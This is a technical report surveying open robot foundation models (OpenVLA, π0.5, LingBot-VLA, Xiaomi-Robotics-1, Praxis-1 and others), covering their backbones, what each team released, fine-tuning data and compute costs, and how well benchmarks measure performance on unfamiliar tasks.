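Developers argue that video is the better starting point because it shows how things move. Web text and images did not teach RT-2 new physical skills, but video of people pouring, folding and opening things might supply some of what robot recordings lack. 1X's *From Video to Action* makes this case for NEO and reports that its model handles new objects, motions and tasks without pretraining on large amounts of robot data. 1X also relies on NEO's human-like body, which makes it easier to transfer what people do in videos to the robot. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents an open-weight model with seven billion parameters and argues that images, video and audio offer far more training material than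 robot demonstrations.

A video shows what happened but not the commands that would make a particular robot do it, so most world-action models still need recordings from the robot they are to control. Black Forest Labs trains its model on video and movements together, then fine-tunes it for each type of robot.

In results Black Forest Labs published in September 2026, its own model scored 42.9% on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano scored 36.8%. Both beat π0.5, the best open VLA, which scored 28.0%. Two other open world-action models, DreamZero and a smaller Cosmos model, scored below π0.5, at 25.7% and 22.9%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of starting from video.

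Generating video takes a lot of processing. Cosmos 3 Nano needs about 4.7 times as much as π0.5 for each second of robot motion on the same data-centre GPU. Black Forest Labs trained a version of its model to produce its output in a single step, which made it 1.3 to 2.3 times faster than π0.5 by the same measure while still scoring 38.3%. This version predicts 2.13 seconds of motion at a time, compared with one second for π0.5, so each prediction does not necessarily finish sooner.

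## Open robot models, the released models beneath them, and their closed rivals

Robot developers can use almost any released vision-language model as a backbone, but most have settled on a few. The table lists the main open VLAs, the model each team started from, and what the team published.

| Robot model | Presented | Developer | Backbone | Backbone's developer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
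| OpenVLA | June 2024 | Stanford, Berkeley and others | Prismatic-7B, containing Llama 2 | Meta (Llama 2) | Weights, code, training data |
| π0 | October 2024 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | Google | Weights and code, February 2025 |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | Google | Weights and code, September 2025 |
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | Hugging Face | SmolVLM2 | Hugging Face | Weights, code, training data |
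| GR00T N1.6 | 2025 | NVIDIA | Cosmos Reason | NVIDIA | Weights |
| LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | Robbyant | Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba | Weights, code, benchmark data |
| MolmoAct2 | May 2026 | Allen Institute for AI | Molmo2-ER, containing Qwen3 | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Weights, code, training data |
| Qwen-VLA | May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | Technical report; no weights as of 30 May 2026 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | July 2026 | Robbyant | Not named | Not named | Weights, code |
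| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | Xiaomi | Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | Weights and code, August 2026 |

### Which backbones carry them

Eight of these ten models have both published weights and a known backbone, and six of the eight are built on another organisation's model. Three use Alibaba's Qwen family, two use Google's PaliGemma and one uses Meta's Llama 2. The other two, from Hugging Face and NVIDIA, use their developers' own backbones. Alibaba also built a robot model on its own backbone, but had not published the weights when *Qwen Announces VLA Model That Controls Robots Across Different Hardware* (2026) appeared at the end of May. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, credit some of LingBot-VLA 2.0's gains to a "stronger VLM backbone" but do not name it.

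The MolmoAct2 row simplifies the model's lineage. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) started from a VLM that they had derived from the 4B version of Molmo2 and specialised for spatial questions. The comparisons in *Molmo2* (2026) list Alibaba's Qwen3 as the 4B version's base language model. The Allen Institute also trains its own language model, OLMo, and had made a 7B Molmo2 from it, but the robot model uses Alibaba's.

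OpenVLA is built on Llama 2 and MolmoAct2 on Qwen3. Both language models handle only text, so outside developers added both vision and movement. The other four (π0, π0.5, LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1) started from models to which Google or Alibaba had already added vision, so their developers added only movement. Robbyant, which developed LingBot-VLA, is not entirely an outsider, since it belongs to Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate.

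Robot developers' preferred base models have changed quickly. In 2024 Llama 2 was a common choice, and *CogACT* (2024) describes another VLA built on it through Prismatic. Physical Intelligence moved to PaliGemma, and by 2026 much of the field had moved to Qwen. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* lists several more robot models on Qwen backbones (DexVLA, VLA Foundry and InternVLA-A1) and gives reasons for choosing Qwen3-VL, including its handling of fine visual detail and of events over time. If Alibaba stopped publishing small VLMs, robot developers could keep using the existing ones or go back to PaliGemma, so no single company's release policy controls the supply.

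Released Qwen models also label training data, so they can contribute to a robot model even when they are not its backbone. A VLA needs an instruction to go with each movement, but robot recordings often have poor descriptions or none. For the first LingBot-VLA, described in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), people cut the videos into steps and a large Qwen3-VL wrote the instructions. For version 2.0, a 27B Qwen model did both jobs. Xiaomi's team used another 27B Qwen model to describe more than 100,000 hours of clips in about two weeks, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

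### What developers publish

Robot models described as open differ in what they release. Weights and fine-tuning code let outsiders run and adapt a model, but retraining it from scratch also requires the robot data, which few companies publish. Fang and colleagues complain that most robot models that aren't closed release only their weights. Their own release includes 720 hours of new recordings from a pair of low-cost arms, which they describe as the largest open two-armed dataset, and cleaned-up versions of two public collections. However, their model is built on Qwen3, whose training data Alibaba has not published.

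The unpublished datasets are far larger. LingBot-VLA trained on about 20,000 hours of robot recordings, and version 2.0 trained on about 60,000 hours of data. Most of that data came from 20 types of robot, and 10,000 hours were first-person videos of people using their hands.

Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. Their software dropped recordings with jerky motion and those in which the robot barely moved for more than 95% of the time. People then compared each video with a drawing of the robot reconstructed from its logged joint positions, and removed the recordings that did not match. For the human videos, software estimated the camera's path and the pose of the hands, producing data similar to a recording of robot movements.

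Xiaomi trained its model in two stages. The first used only recordings from handheld grippers with cameras, which people carried through homes, shops, factories and offices for over 100,000 hours. This method avoids the slow work of guiding a robot by remote control. The second stage used 10,000 hours of robot data to connect what the model had learned to particular robot bodies and ordinary instructions.

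The newer releases also work with more kinds of robot bodies. OpenVLA's seven numbers describe one arm with a gripper. LingBot-VLA 2.0 has 55 slots, with separate groups for two arms, grippers, fingered hands, waist, head and a wheeled base, and a robot that lacks a part leaves its slots empty. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) instead begins each instruction with a sentence that names the robot, says whether it has one arm or two, and gives the number of movements per second. The same network then outputs commands in that robot's own format, with no separate output layer for each body.

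In the January study, success on new tasks kept rising as pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Xiaomi's team found that both more data and larger models, from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, gave better results on real robots in rooms the model had never seen. In the earlier comparisons, larger backbones of about this size helped little, but most of those comparisons used far less robot data, and a larger model may need more data to benefit from its size.

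The improvement from LingBot-VLA to version 2.0 was less impressive. The team trained each model on nine two-armed tasks at once and tested it on two robots. Average success rose from 30.0% to 34.4% on one robot and stayed at 15.6% on the other, despite three times the data and several design changes. The new model did get further through the tasks before failing, with partial-progress scores rising by 8 points on the first robot and 2 on the second.

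### Open world-action models

The open models that start from video have a different ancestry.

| Robot model | Weights published | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | June 2026 | NVIDIA | Trained by NVIDIA on images, video, audio, text and movements |
| FLUX 3 Action | September 2026 | Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3, the company's own image, video and audio model |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's Cosmos |
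| Praxis-1 | November 2026 | Runway | Runway's own video model |

In all four cases, the company that made the robot model also made the model underneath. FLUX 3 Action and Praxis-1 are not built around a released text model. Cosmos 3 is less clear. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that Cosmos 3's 20 trillion tokens of training data included text as well as nearly a billion images and 400 million videos. According to NVIDIA, Cosmos 3 pairs a video generator with a "reasoner" that produces its output token by token, as a language model does.

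NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 was a VLA integrated with Cosmos Reason, the company's vision-language model, but the later GR00T 2 is a world-action model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement, reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of those tasks. This is a lenient measure, since a task would count as completed even if the robot failed nine times before succeeding.

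When Black Forest Labs or Runway builds a robot model on its own base model, it adds the physical ability itself and can test it before release. Meta could not do this with OpenVLA, which others built on its released Llama 2 language model. Outsiders can also adapt video models, as a Stanford team did with OpenWAM, which turned another developer's released video generator, Wan2.2, into a robot controller.

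### The closed systems

Google DeepMind has kept the movement models in its Gemini Robotics line closed. It launched the first in March 2025, built on its Gemini 2.0 language model. The company reported that this model more than doubled the scores of other leading VLAs on the company's own tests of unfamiliar situations. A smaller version that runs on the robot followed in June 2025. Google DeepMind initially gave access to selected testers, including the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics.

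A companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, answers questions about a scene, plans, and calls other programs to carry out the plan. Google made the latest version, ER 2, available to developers in July 2026, so outsiders can query the planning half of the system through Google's servers but cannot download it.

Physical Intelligence has released its older models but kept its newer ones closed. In November 2025 it presented π\*0.6, which improves by practising on the robot, learning from its own attempts and from a human operator's corrections. The company showed it folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. When Black Forest Labs compared robot models in September 2026, it still described π0.5 as the strongest open VLA.

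In 2026 Generalist, a start-up that trains robot models on very large amounts of recorded manipulation, reported an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. Generalist may also have had a large lead in data. In November 2025 it reported more than 270,000 hours of recordings for GEN-1's predecessor, GEN-0, well over twice what Xiaomi used eight months later.

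Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, presented Helix in February 2025. Helix has a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which interprets the scene several times a second, and a much smaller network that sends commands to the humanoid's upper body 200 times a second. Figure has published videos of its robots at work, including one in which two robots put away groceries together. Its evidence comes from its own robots and tasks.

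Two of these closed systems contain released models. Figure described the larger part of Helix as an open-weight VLM but did not name it, and Physical Intelligence built its 0.6 models on Google's Gemma 3. A table of open robot models therefore understates how far released models have spread into robotics. Outsiders can study how robot training changed Llama 2 in OpenVLA, but they cannot do this for the model in Helix.

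### How far behind the open models are

The table gives a rough first answer by showing the time between a model's first presentation and the day anyone could download it or an open counterpart.

| First presented | Downloadable weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, July 2023 | OpenVLA, from other developers, June 2024 | 11 months |
| π0, October 2024 | The same model, February 2025 | About 3 months |
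| π0.5, April 2025 | The same model, September 2025 | About 5 months |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | The same model, August 2026 | About 1 month |
| Praxis-1, September 2026 | The same model, November 2026 | About 2 months |

Only in the RT-2 row did outsiders catch up with a closed system. In the others, a company held back its own model and then released it, so the gap reflects a business decision. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi released the model in August, the month after introducing it. Runway promised open weights when it first announced Praxis-1.

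The short gaps also come from a biased sample, because the table leaves out models that their developers have not released. π\*0.6 was still unreleased at the time of the September 2026 comparison, when it was ten months old, twice the gap for π0.5. If companies keep their best models and publish the ones they have moved on from, the average gap among released models will look small however far ahead the unreleased ones are.

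Direct comparisons would be better evidence, but there are only a few. In the oldest, *OpenVLA*, Kim and colleagues reported a 16.5-point lead over the closed RT-2-X and attributed it partly to cleaner data. A later review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), concludes more cautiously that OpenVLA matched RT-2-X, and that OpenVLA-OFT, the faster fine-tuned version, narrowed the gap to proprietary systems. OpenVLA-OFT's main rival in tests on a real two-armed robot was π0, which OpenVLA-OFT's developers could fine-tune only because its weights were public, so those tests give little idea of how OpenVLA-OFT compares with a model that is still closed.

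A second comparison covers reasoning about a scene, with no robot involved. Fang and colleagues tested Molmo2-ER, the backbone of MolmoAct2, on 13 sets of questions about such things as distances, positions and how a scene looks from another angle. It did better on 9 of the 13 than every other model they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had presented about eight months earlier. The Allen Institute had trained Molmo2-ER on 3.3 million examples of just these skills, so the result doesn't establish that open models lag closed ones by less than eight months. When Zhang and colleagues turned VLMs with similar extra training into robot policies, the policies controlled robots no better than those built from the original VLMs.

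The simulated RoboLab-120 benchmark comes closest to a shared test of open and closed policies. In the table that Black Forest Labs published, its own open model scored 42.9%, ahead of the closed entries OASIS WAM (39.0%), Phoenix (34.4%) and BiMind v0.1 (33.3%). Runway has since reported 46.2% for Praxis-1 over 1,200 attempts. Open models lead the closed ones on this benchmark, but Gemini Robotics, GEN-1 and Helix are not among the closed entries that scored above π0.5. Runway calls Praxis-1 the best world-action model on the leaderboard and better than every open VLA, so a closed VLA or another kind of system could still rank higher.

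Results on different tests cannot fill the gap, because the choice of tasks changes the score so much. The published π0.5 is a good illustration, since several teams have used it as a baseline:

- On a simulated two-armed benchmark with tidy scenes, it succeeded 82.7% of the time in Wu and colleagues' January study.
- On four difficult hand-coordination tasks chosen by Xiaomi, it succeeded 40% of the time, against 75% for Xiaomi's own model.
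- On RoboLab-120 it scored 28.0%.
- On the 100 real-world tasks of a benchmark called GM-100, again in the January study, it averaged 13.0%.

These scores come from the same starting weights, fine-tuned and tested in different ways, and they differ by a factor of six. GEN-1's 99% could reflect a much better model, easier tasks or more practice on each task. Comparing it with the 16.9% that LingBot-VLA averaged on GM-100 would require running both models on the same tasks.

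Small samples add to the uncertainty, even between open models that everyone can test. On one robot, LingBot-VLA 2.0 beat π0.5 by 34.4% to 32.2% across nine tasks. Every task score is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task, so the lead is about two successes in 90 attempts. The January comparison is much firmer. It covered 22,500 attempts on 25 robots, and LingBot-VLA led π0.5 by about four percentage points. Robbyant, which makes LingBot-VLA, ran both comparisons.

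Closed developers can download any open model and test it on their own robots, but open developers can rarely test closed models the same way. The OpenVLA team, for example, could query RT-2-X but not retrain it. Fine-tuning on the target robot is standard practice for VLAs, so a comparison that allows it for only one model is weak evidence of which is better. Outside researchers have not been able to query GEN-1 or Helix at all, and they lack the robots and task data behind the companies' reported results. The gap between open models and the closed frontier since 2025 will remain unknown until a company enters its best policy in a test run by somebody else. It could be a few months or well over a year.

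## Demonstrations and computing needed to adapt an open model

A published robot model seldom works well on a new arm without further training, so users normally fine-tune it on recordings from their own robot. The OpenVLA team did this with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, and the least compute-intensive method that worked well took 10 to 15 hours on one data-centre GPU. Two outside groups fine-tuned OpenVLA on similar amounts of data and got far worse results.

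### From recordings to a policy

Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, and describe each step of the adaptation in *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform*. About 1.2% of OpenVLA's training data came from a UR5, so the model already had some training on this type of arm.

The first step was to collect demonstrations, mostly with a script that moved the arm through a list of positions (above the apple, at the apple, above the bowl) while a camera recorded the scene. Scripts produce data quickly, but the motions are very similar. For one dataset, a person instead moved the arm through the task by hand, and the robot then repeated the motion while the cameras recorded.

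The recordings also have to match the format the model learned from. OpenVLA takes one image from a fixed camera, and each movement is the change in the gripper's position since the previous step. If the gripper goes from 30.0 cm to 31.2 cm from the arm's base along one axis, the movement is +1.2 cm. Recording the same motion ten times a second instead of five gives steps of 0.6 cm, so a policy that learned at one rate and runs at the other will move at the wrong speed. The recorded direction of a movement depends on whether the software measures from the base or from the gripper. Pauses also have to be removed, since they can make a policy freeze, as RT-2-X did.

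The software then rescales the numbers to a standard range, and a mistake here can spoil a whole training run. The training log *Grasp-SFT v1* (2026) describes a run on 5,000 generated demonstrations of a pick-and-place task, about 16 times as many as before, meant to improve on a success rate of 44 in 100. The developers stopped it two-thirds of the way through because the scaling table cut off the values for two wrist joints well short of their real range. Results on the real-robot part of the test had been getting worse during training.

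After fine-tuning, Hochedel and Lalonde compared the model's predictions with recorded movements before letting it control the arm from live images. If the arm fails, the usual remedy is to record more demonstrations of the situations where it failed. Nearly all of Hochedel and Lalonde's recordings showed successful attempts, so the models had few examples of how to recover from a small error.

### OpenVLA on seven new tasks

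The experiments in *OpenVLA* used a Franka, a seven-joint arm common in research laboratories. For six tasks, the arm stood on a table and made five movements a second. For the seventh, sweeping small objects into a dustpan, it stood on a movable desk and made 15 a second.

The team fine-tuned all of OpenVLA's weights and trained three other policies on the same demonstrations: Diffusion Policy, which started from scratch; Octo, a 93-million-parameter model already trained on data from many robots; and OpenVLA's underlying vision-language model without the robot pretraining. The team tested each policy in 129 attempts.

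| Task | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | Octo | VLM without robot pretraining | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put carrot in bowl | 50 | 67% | 33% | 47% | 60% |
| Pour corn into pot | 50 | 93% | 0% | 13% | 53% |
| Turn pot upright | 10 | 83% | 27% | 70% | 93% |
| Move the named object onto a plate | 150 | 19% | 31% | 17% | 69% |
| Knock over the named object | 70 | 28% | 67% | 69% | 78% |
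| Cover the named object with a towel | 45 | 17% | 92% | 44% | 50% |
| Sweep objects into a dustpan | 70 | 35% | 38% | 22% | 58% |
| All 129 attempts | | 45% | 42% | 38% | 65% |

Each figure combines attempts under familiar conditions with attempts in which the team changed something, such as the tablecloth or the objects. Five of the tasks allowed half credit for partial success.

Training from scratch was enough for the first three tasks, where the instruction was always the same. Diffusion Policy, trained this way, scored 81% on them, compared with 69% for OpenVLA and 20% for Octo. When the instruction named one of several objects, Diffusion Policy fell to 21%, while OpenVLA scored 66% and Octo 63%. OpenVLA's advantage over Octo therefore came almost entirely from the single-instruction tasks. OpenVLA was the only policy to score at least 50% on every task.

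The number of demonstrations did not predict success across tasks. OpenVLA turned the pot upright in nearly every attempt after training on ten demonstrations, but succeeded in only 50% of attempts at the towel task after training on 45. Octo reached 92% on the towel task with the same demonstrations. Each policy made only 15 to 30 attempts per task, so even a 20-point gap on a single task could be due to chance.

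Diffusion Policy did well partly because it received two time steps of images and joint positions and predicted several movements at once. When the team restricted it to one image and one movement at a time, as OpenVLA is, its score fell from 48.5% to 43.4% on the tabletop tasks and from 35.0% to 26.7% on sweeping.

### Training 1.4% of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

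W′ = W + BA

A typical weight matrix W in Llama 2 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Their product is the same size as W, but together they hold only 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many. Training needs less memory because the software stores gradients and other working values only for the numbers it updates.

*OpenVLA* compared LoRA with other ways of training part of the model, using 33 attempts per method on the carrot and plate tasks.

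| What the team trained | Weights trained | GPU memory | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 million | 163.3 GB | 69.7% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 million | 156.2 GB | 47.0% |
| Vision encoder, word embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 64.0 GB | 62.1% |
| Word embeddings and last layer | 465 million | 51.4 GB | 30.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 195 million | 60.5 GB | 68.2% |
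| LoRA, rank 32 | 98 million | 59.7 GB | 68.2% |

LoRA at rank 32 trained about a fifth as many weights as the last-layer method and did more than twice as well. This seems to be because LoRA adjusts every linear layer, including those in the vision encoder. Both methods that left the encoder unchanged did badly.

LoRA may not match full fine-tuning as closely as their scores suggest. The scores differ by half a success in 33 attempts, but each has a standard error of more than seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The test also used a smaller variant of OpenVLA that has one image encoder and was trained on less robot data.

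Full fine-tuning kept eight A100 GPUs busy for 5 to 15 hours per task, which is 40 to 120 GPU-hours. LoRA needed one A100 for 10 to 15 hours. The original training run took 21,500 GPU-hours, so a LoRA run uses less than a thousandth of that. Rental prices differ between providers, but at an illustrative $2 per A100-hour, the costs are:

- $20 to $30 per task for LoRA
- $80 to $240 per task for full fine-tuning
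- $43,000 for the original training run

*OpenVLA* presents LoRA as a way to fine-tune on consumer GPUs. The run in the table needed 59.7 GB, about two and a half times the memory of an RTX 4090, because it used a batch size of 16. Smaller batches would need less.

### Newer models and harder tasks

By 2026, developers were adapting newer models to harder tasks, often with much more data. Most of the results come from the companies that made the models.

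| Model | Who adapted it | Data per task | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | Robbyant, its developer | 130 demonstrations | 100 tasks on four types of two-armed robot | 16.9% |
| π0.5 | Robbyant | 130 demonstrations | The same 100 tasks | 13.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi, its developer | Under 10 hours on average | Four dexterous tasks | 75% |
| π0.5 | Xiaomi | Under 10 hours on average | The same four tasks | 40% |
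| Praxis-1 | Runway, its developer, with Noble Machines | 30 minutes | Clearing a pile of planks | 6 of 10 attempts |

Wu and colleagues, who built LingBot-VLA, counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished every step within three minutes. Scores were higher when measured by steps completed, averaging 35% for LingBot-VLA and 27% for π0.5. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task and failed all 15 at dozens of others, with the same number of demonstrations for each task.

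Pretraining affects how well a model performs after training on a given set of demonstrations. On eight of the tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations than π0.5 did with 130. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded 14.3% of the time on the one robot that featured heavily in its pretraining and between 3% and 7% on the other three.

Wu and colleagues' software processed 261 examples a second on eight GPUs, and they trained for 20 passes through the data. If each of the 130 recordings lasted 30 seconds and contained 30 images a second, the run would take roughly two and a half hours, or 20 GPU-hours, which is close to the LoRA figure for OpenVLA.

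Demonstrations have grown much more than computing in Xiaomi's tests. Fifty recordings of 12 seconds each, the length in Hochedel and Lalonde's first dataset, total ten minutes, while *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports just under ten hours per task. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours for most tasks when it fine-tuned its latest model on a set of household challenges. The model solved the hardest task in three of the five categories.

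Praxis-1 needed far less data. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, relays Runway's report that the model learned a plank-handling routine for a legged humanoid from half an hour of examples. Its six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. Runway says Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits each.

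SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as OpenVLA. In the guide it published with the model in 2025, Hugging Face recommended about 50 demonstrations and estimated that training would take four hours on one A100.

Closed models may already need much less data and computing to adapt. The Rundown AI reports that in Generalist's own tests, its GEN-1.5 model, announced in August 2026, averaged 59% on ten short, simple tasks after receiving 3 to 12 seconds of a single demonstration, with no change to its weights. Brief training on five minutes of data raised the average to 83%.

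### Adaptations by outside groups

Hochedel and Lalonde built six datasets of 30 to 120 recordings for their UR5e robot arm, within the range that had worked for the OpenVLA team. During fine-tuning with LoRA, OpenVLA soon predicted every training movement correctly, but it did almost as well in training when they replaced the camera images with black ones. The model had apparently memorised the motions without using the images.

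OpenVLA-OFT trained more normally and predicted plausible movements one step at a time. When each prediction determined where the arm went next, the path drifted steadily away from the demonstrated one. A much simpler policy with a small image network drifted less on the same data, so the recordings were not the only problem. Hochedel and Lalonde judged the paths by their shape and gave no success rates. They blame the combined data, software and control system more than the models' capacity.

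Hu and colleagues measured success on construction tasks in a simulator. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models on 100 demonstrations of moving a panel from a desk to a stand and 200 of lifting one from the ground into a tilted frame, then gave each model 50 attempts. The table shows how often each model completed each stage.

| Model | Scene | Picked up the panel | Placed it | Aligned it |
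|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Desk, 100 demonstrations | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| π0.5 | Ground, 200 demonstrations | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| OpenVLA | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two π models worked in different scenes with different amounts of data, so their scores don't show how much better π0.5 is. OpenVLA never picked up a panel, although its training error fell to about the same level as the other two models'. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its single camera, which gives a poor view of a thin, flat panel, and to its output of one movement at a time. Simulation alone is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenVLA averaged 76.5% on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

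Both outside results with OpenVLA fall well below the developers' own, which were at least 50% on each of seven tasks. Scores for π0.5 vary too much with the choice of tasks for a similar comparison. A company testing a rival's model also has less reason to spend time tuning it.

### Costs outside the training run

The $20 to $30 for a LoRA run would pay an operator in most rich countries for an hour or two. Collecting demonstrations usually takes longer than that. Physical Intelligence reports that data collection made up most of the work on its household tasks. Wu and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations per task and kept the best 130. With one of the interfaces that Hu and colleagues used, a single demonstration took about three minutes, so 100 would take five hours without breaks. Testing also takes time because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt.

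Published figures also tend to cover only the run that worked. Hochedel and Lalonde tried six datasets without reaching stable control. Some of their training sessions, which they deliberately made long to compare datasets, took about 72 hours on four A100s. That is 288 GPU-hours per session, roughly 20 to 30 times the LoRA figure.

OpenVLA's training script does not test the model on held-out recordings, because its developers found that accuracy on them did not reliably predict success on the robot. A team may therefore learn that a training run has failed only after paying for it and setting up the robot.

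A policy that works in a demonstration may still fail too often to do a job unattended. *OpenVLA* reports that its model typically succeeds less than 90% of the time on the tested tasks, and Physical Intelligence describes its household policies as "often not consistent". Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an open recipe for teaching a two-armed robot to fold clothes, reports 90% success. At that rate, a robot that attempts 100 garments a day would leave about ten for a person to deal with. A job with five such consecutive steps would succeed 59% of the time if each step failed independently and the robot could not retry.

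## How often open robot models succeed on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the success rates in the previous section are for tasks the models had been trained on. Open models do much worse without that training. On the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, Praxis-1 and π0.5 both fail more than half of their attempts. Results on real robots are scarcer and harder to compare. The hardest real-robot test has produced far lower scores.

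### OpenVLA's test in 2024

The OpenVLA team tested its model on two robots without further training. Each policy attempted 17 tasks ten times each on a WidowX arm and 12 tasks five times each on a wheeled Google robot. The tasks differed from the training data. Some had new backgrounds or distracting objects, some had objects in new positions or of new sizes and shapes, and some named things that appeared in no robot recording and that a model could know only from the internet.

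Octo and RT-1-X, two smaller policies without web pretraining, often reached for the wrong object and sometimes waved the arm aimlessly. OpenVLA and RT-2-X usually approached the right object and could recover from a poor grasp.

According to *OpenVLA*, the model's 16.5-point lead over RT-2-X came almost entirely from the WidowX robot. On the Google robot, the two models did about equally well, over only 60 attempts each. The recordings with the empty first movements, a known handicap for RT-2-X, were also from the WidowX. RT-2-X still did better on the WidowX tasks that needed internet knowledge.

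These results are now out of date. The tasks were also only mildly unfamiliar, because much of OpenVLA's training data came from the same two robots.

### Why LIBERO scores are so high

On LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark that most VLA papers use, OpenVLA-OFT reached a 97.1% success rate, and some newer policies score higher. In the standard test, a policy trains on 50 demonstrations of each task, then attempts the same task with the same objects in the same scene, with only slight changes to the starting positions. A policy can therefore do very well by learning roughly one movement per task, with little need to use the instruction or the details of the scene.

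When researchers change the scene, scores collapse. On LIBERO-PRO, even the best of Yu and colleagues' policies failed more than half the time.

A second simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena, has separate scores for scenes with distracting objects, tasks that go beyond the training examples, and long tasks. In the results collected in Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation Simulation on VLA-Arena*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 39.9% of the time and the original OpenVLA 39.6%, whereas OpenVLA-OFT led by about 20 points on LIBERO. On the tasks that go beyond the training examples, the original leads 37.8% to 30.4%. Most of OpenVLA-OFT's gain on LIBERO therefore seems specific to tasks like LIBERO's, at least in these settings.

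People can also tune a policy to a fixed test on purpose. *揭秘具身智能的榜单生意链*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes a student team at a robotics hackathon that had to sort fruit on instruction. In the public round, the team repeatedly fine-tuned its model on the known fruits in their usual places and scored near the top. The same model did much worse in a blind round with new kinds of fruit, distracting objects and a different table layout.

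Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that researchers routinely treat a benchmark score as evidence of general ability, although it measures success under one fixed setup.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons on real robots

The obvious remedy is to let many people test policies on whatever tasks they like, in their own rooms. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) did this at seven universities in *RoboArena*. Each university has the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table. This setup is called the DROID platform, after the dataset that laboratories recorded on it.

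A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why. The policies run on remote servers, usually their developers' own, so a company can enter a closed model without sharing its weights.

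**The ranking.** The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, on which chess's Elo ratings also rest. Each policy gets an ability θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

p(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A's ability is 1 and B's is 0, A should win 73% of the time. This ignores the task. If the task is so hard that both policies fail, the comparison says little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden types of task, t, and use

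p(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ)]

Here νₜ is how common that type is, τₜ is its difficulty, and ψ adjusts for a policy that is unusually good or bad at it. The first σ is the chance that A completes the task, and the bracketed term is the chance that B does not.

Take the same two policies, with no adjustments. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A alone succeeds 39% of the time and B alone 14%. On a task of difficulty 4, the figures are 4.7% and 1.7%. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B to be the only one that succeeds, but nearly all the hard comparisons have no real winner. (The full version of the model has an extra term for ties.)

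The software estimates all of these values from the preferences alone, without anyone labeling the tasks. With the default of 60 task types and seven policies, it must estimate about 550 numbers from 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values keeps the abilities and adjustments from becoming extreme, but the estimates for any one task type must be very rough.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts, and ranked all seven by average progress score. The new formula came closest to this reference ranking, ahead of Elo and plain Bradley–Terry. All three came closer than a conventional laboratory test with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The laboratory test was at some disadvantage, though, because the reference ranking used the same tasks and rooms as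 the comparisons.

The seven policies were the only public ones known to work in new places without further training, and all were derived from PaliGemma or π0. They handled new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds well. They could usually pick things up and put them down, push them, knock them over, or open and close simple things. Tasks involving tools, cloth, precise alignment or instructions with several steps were much harder.

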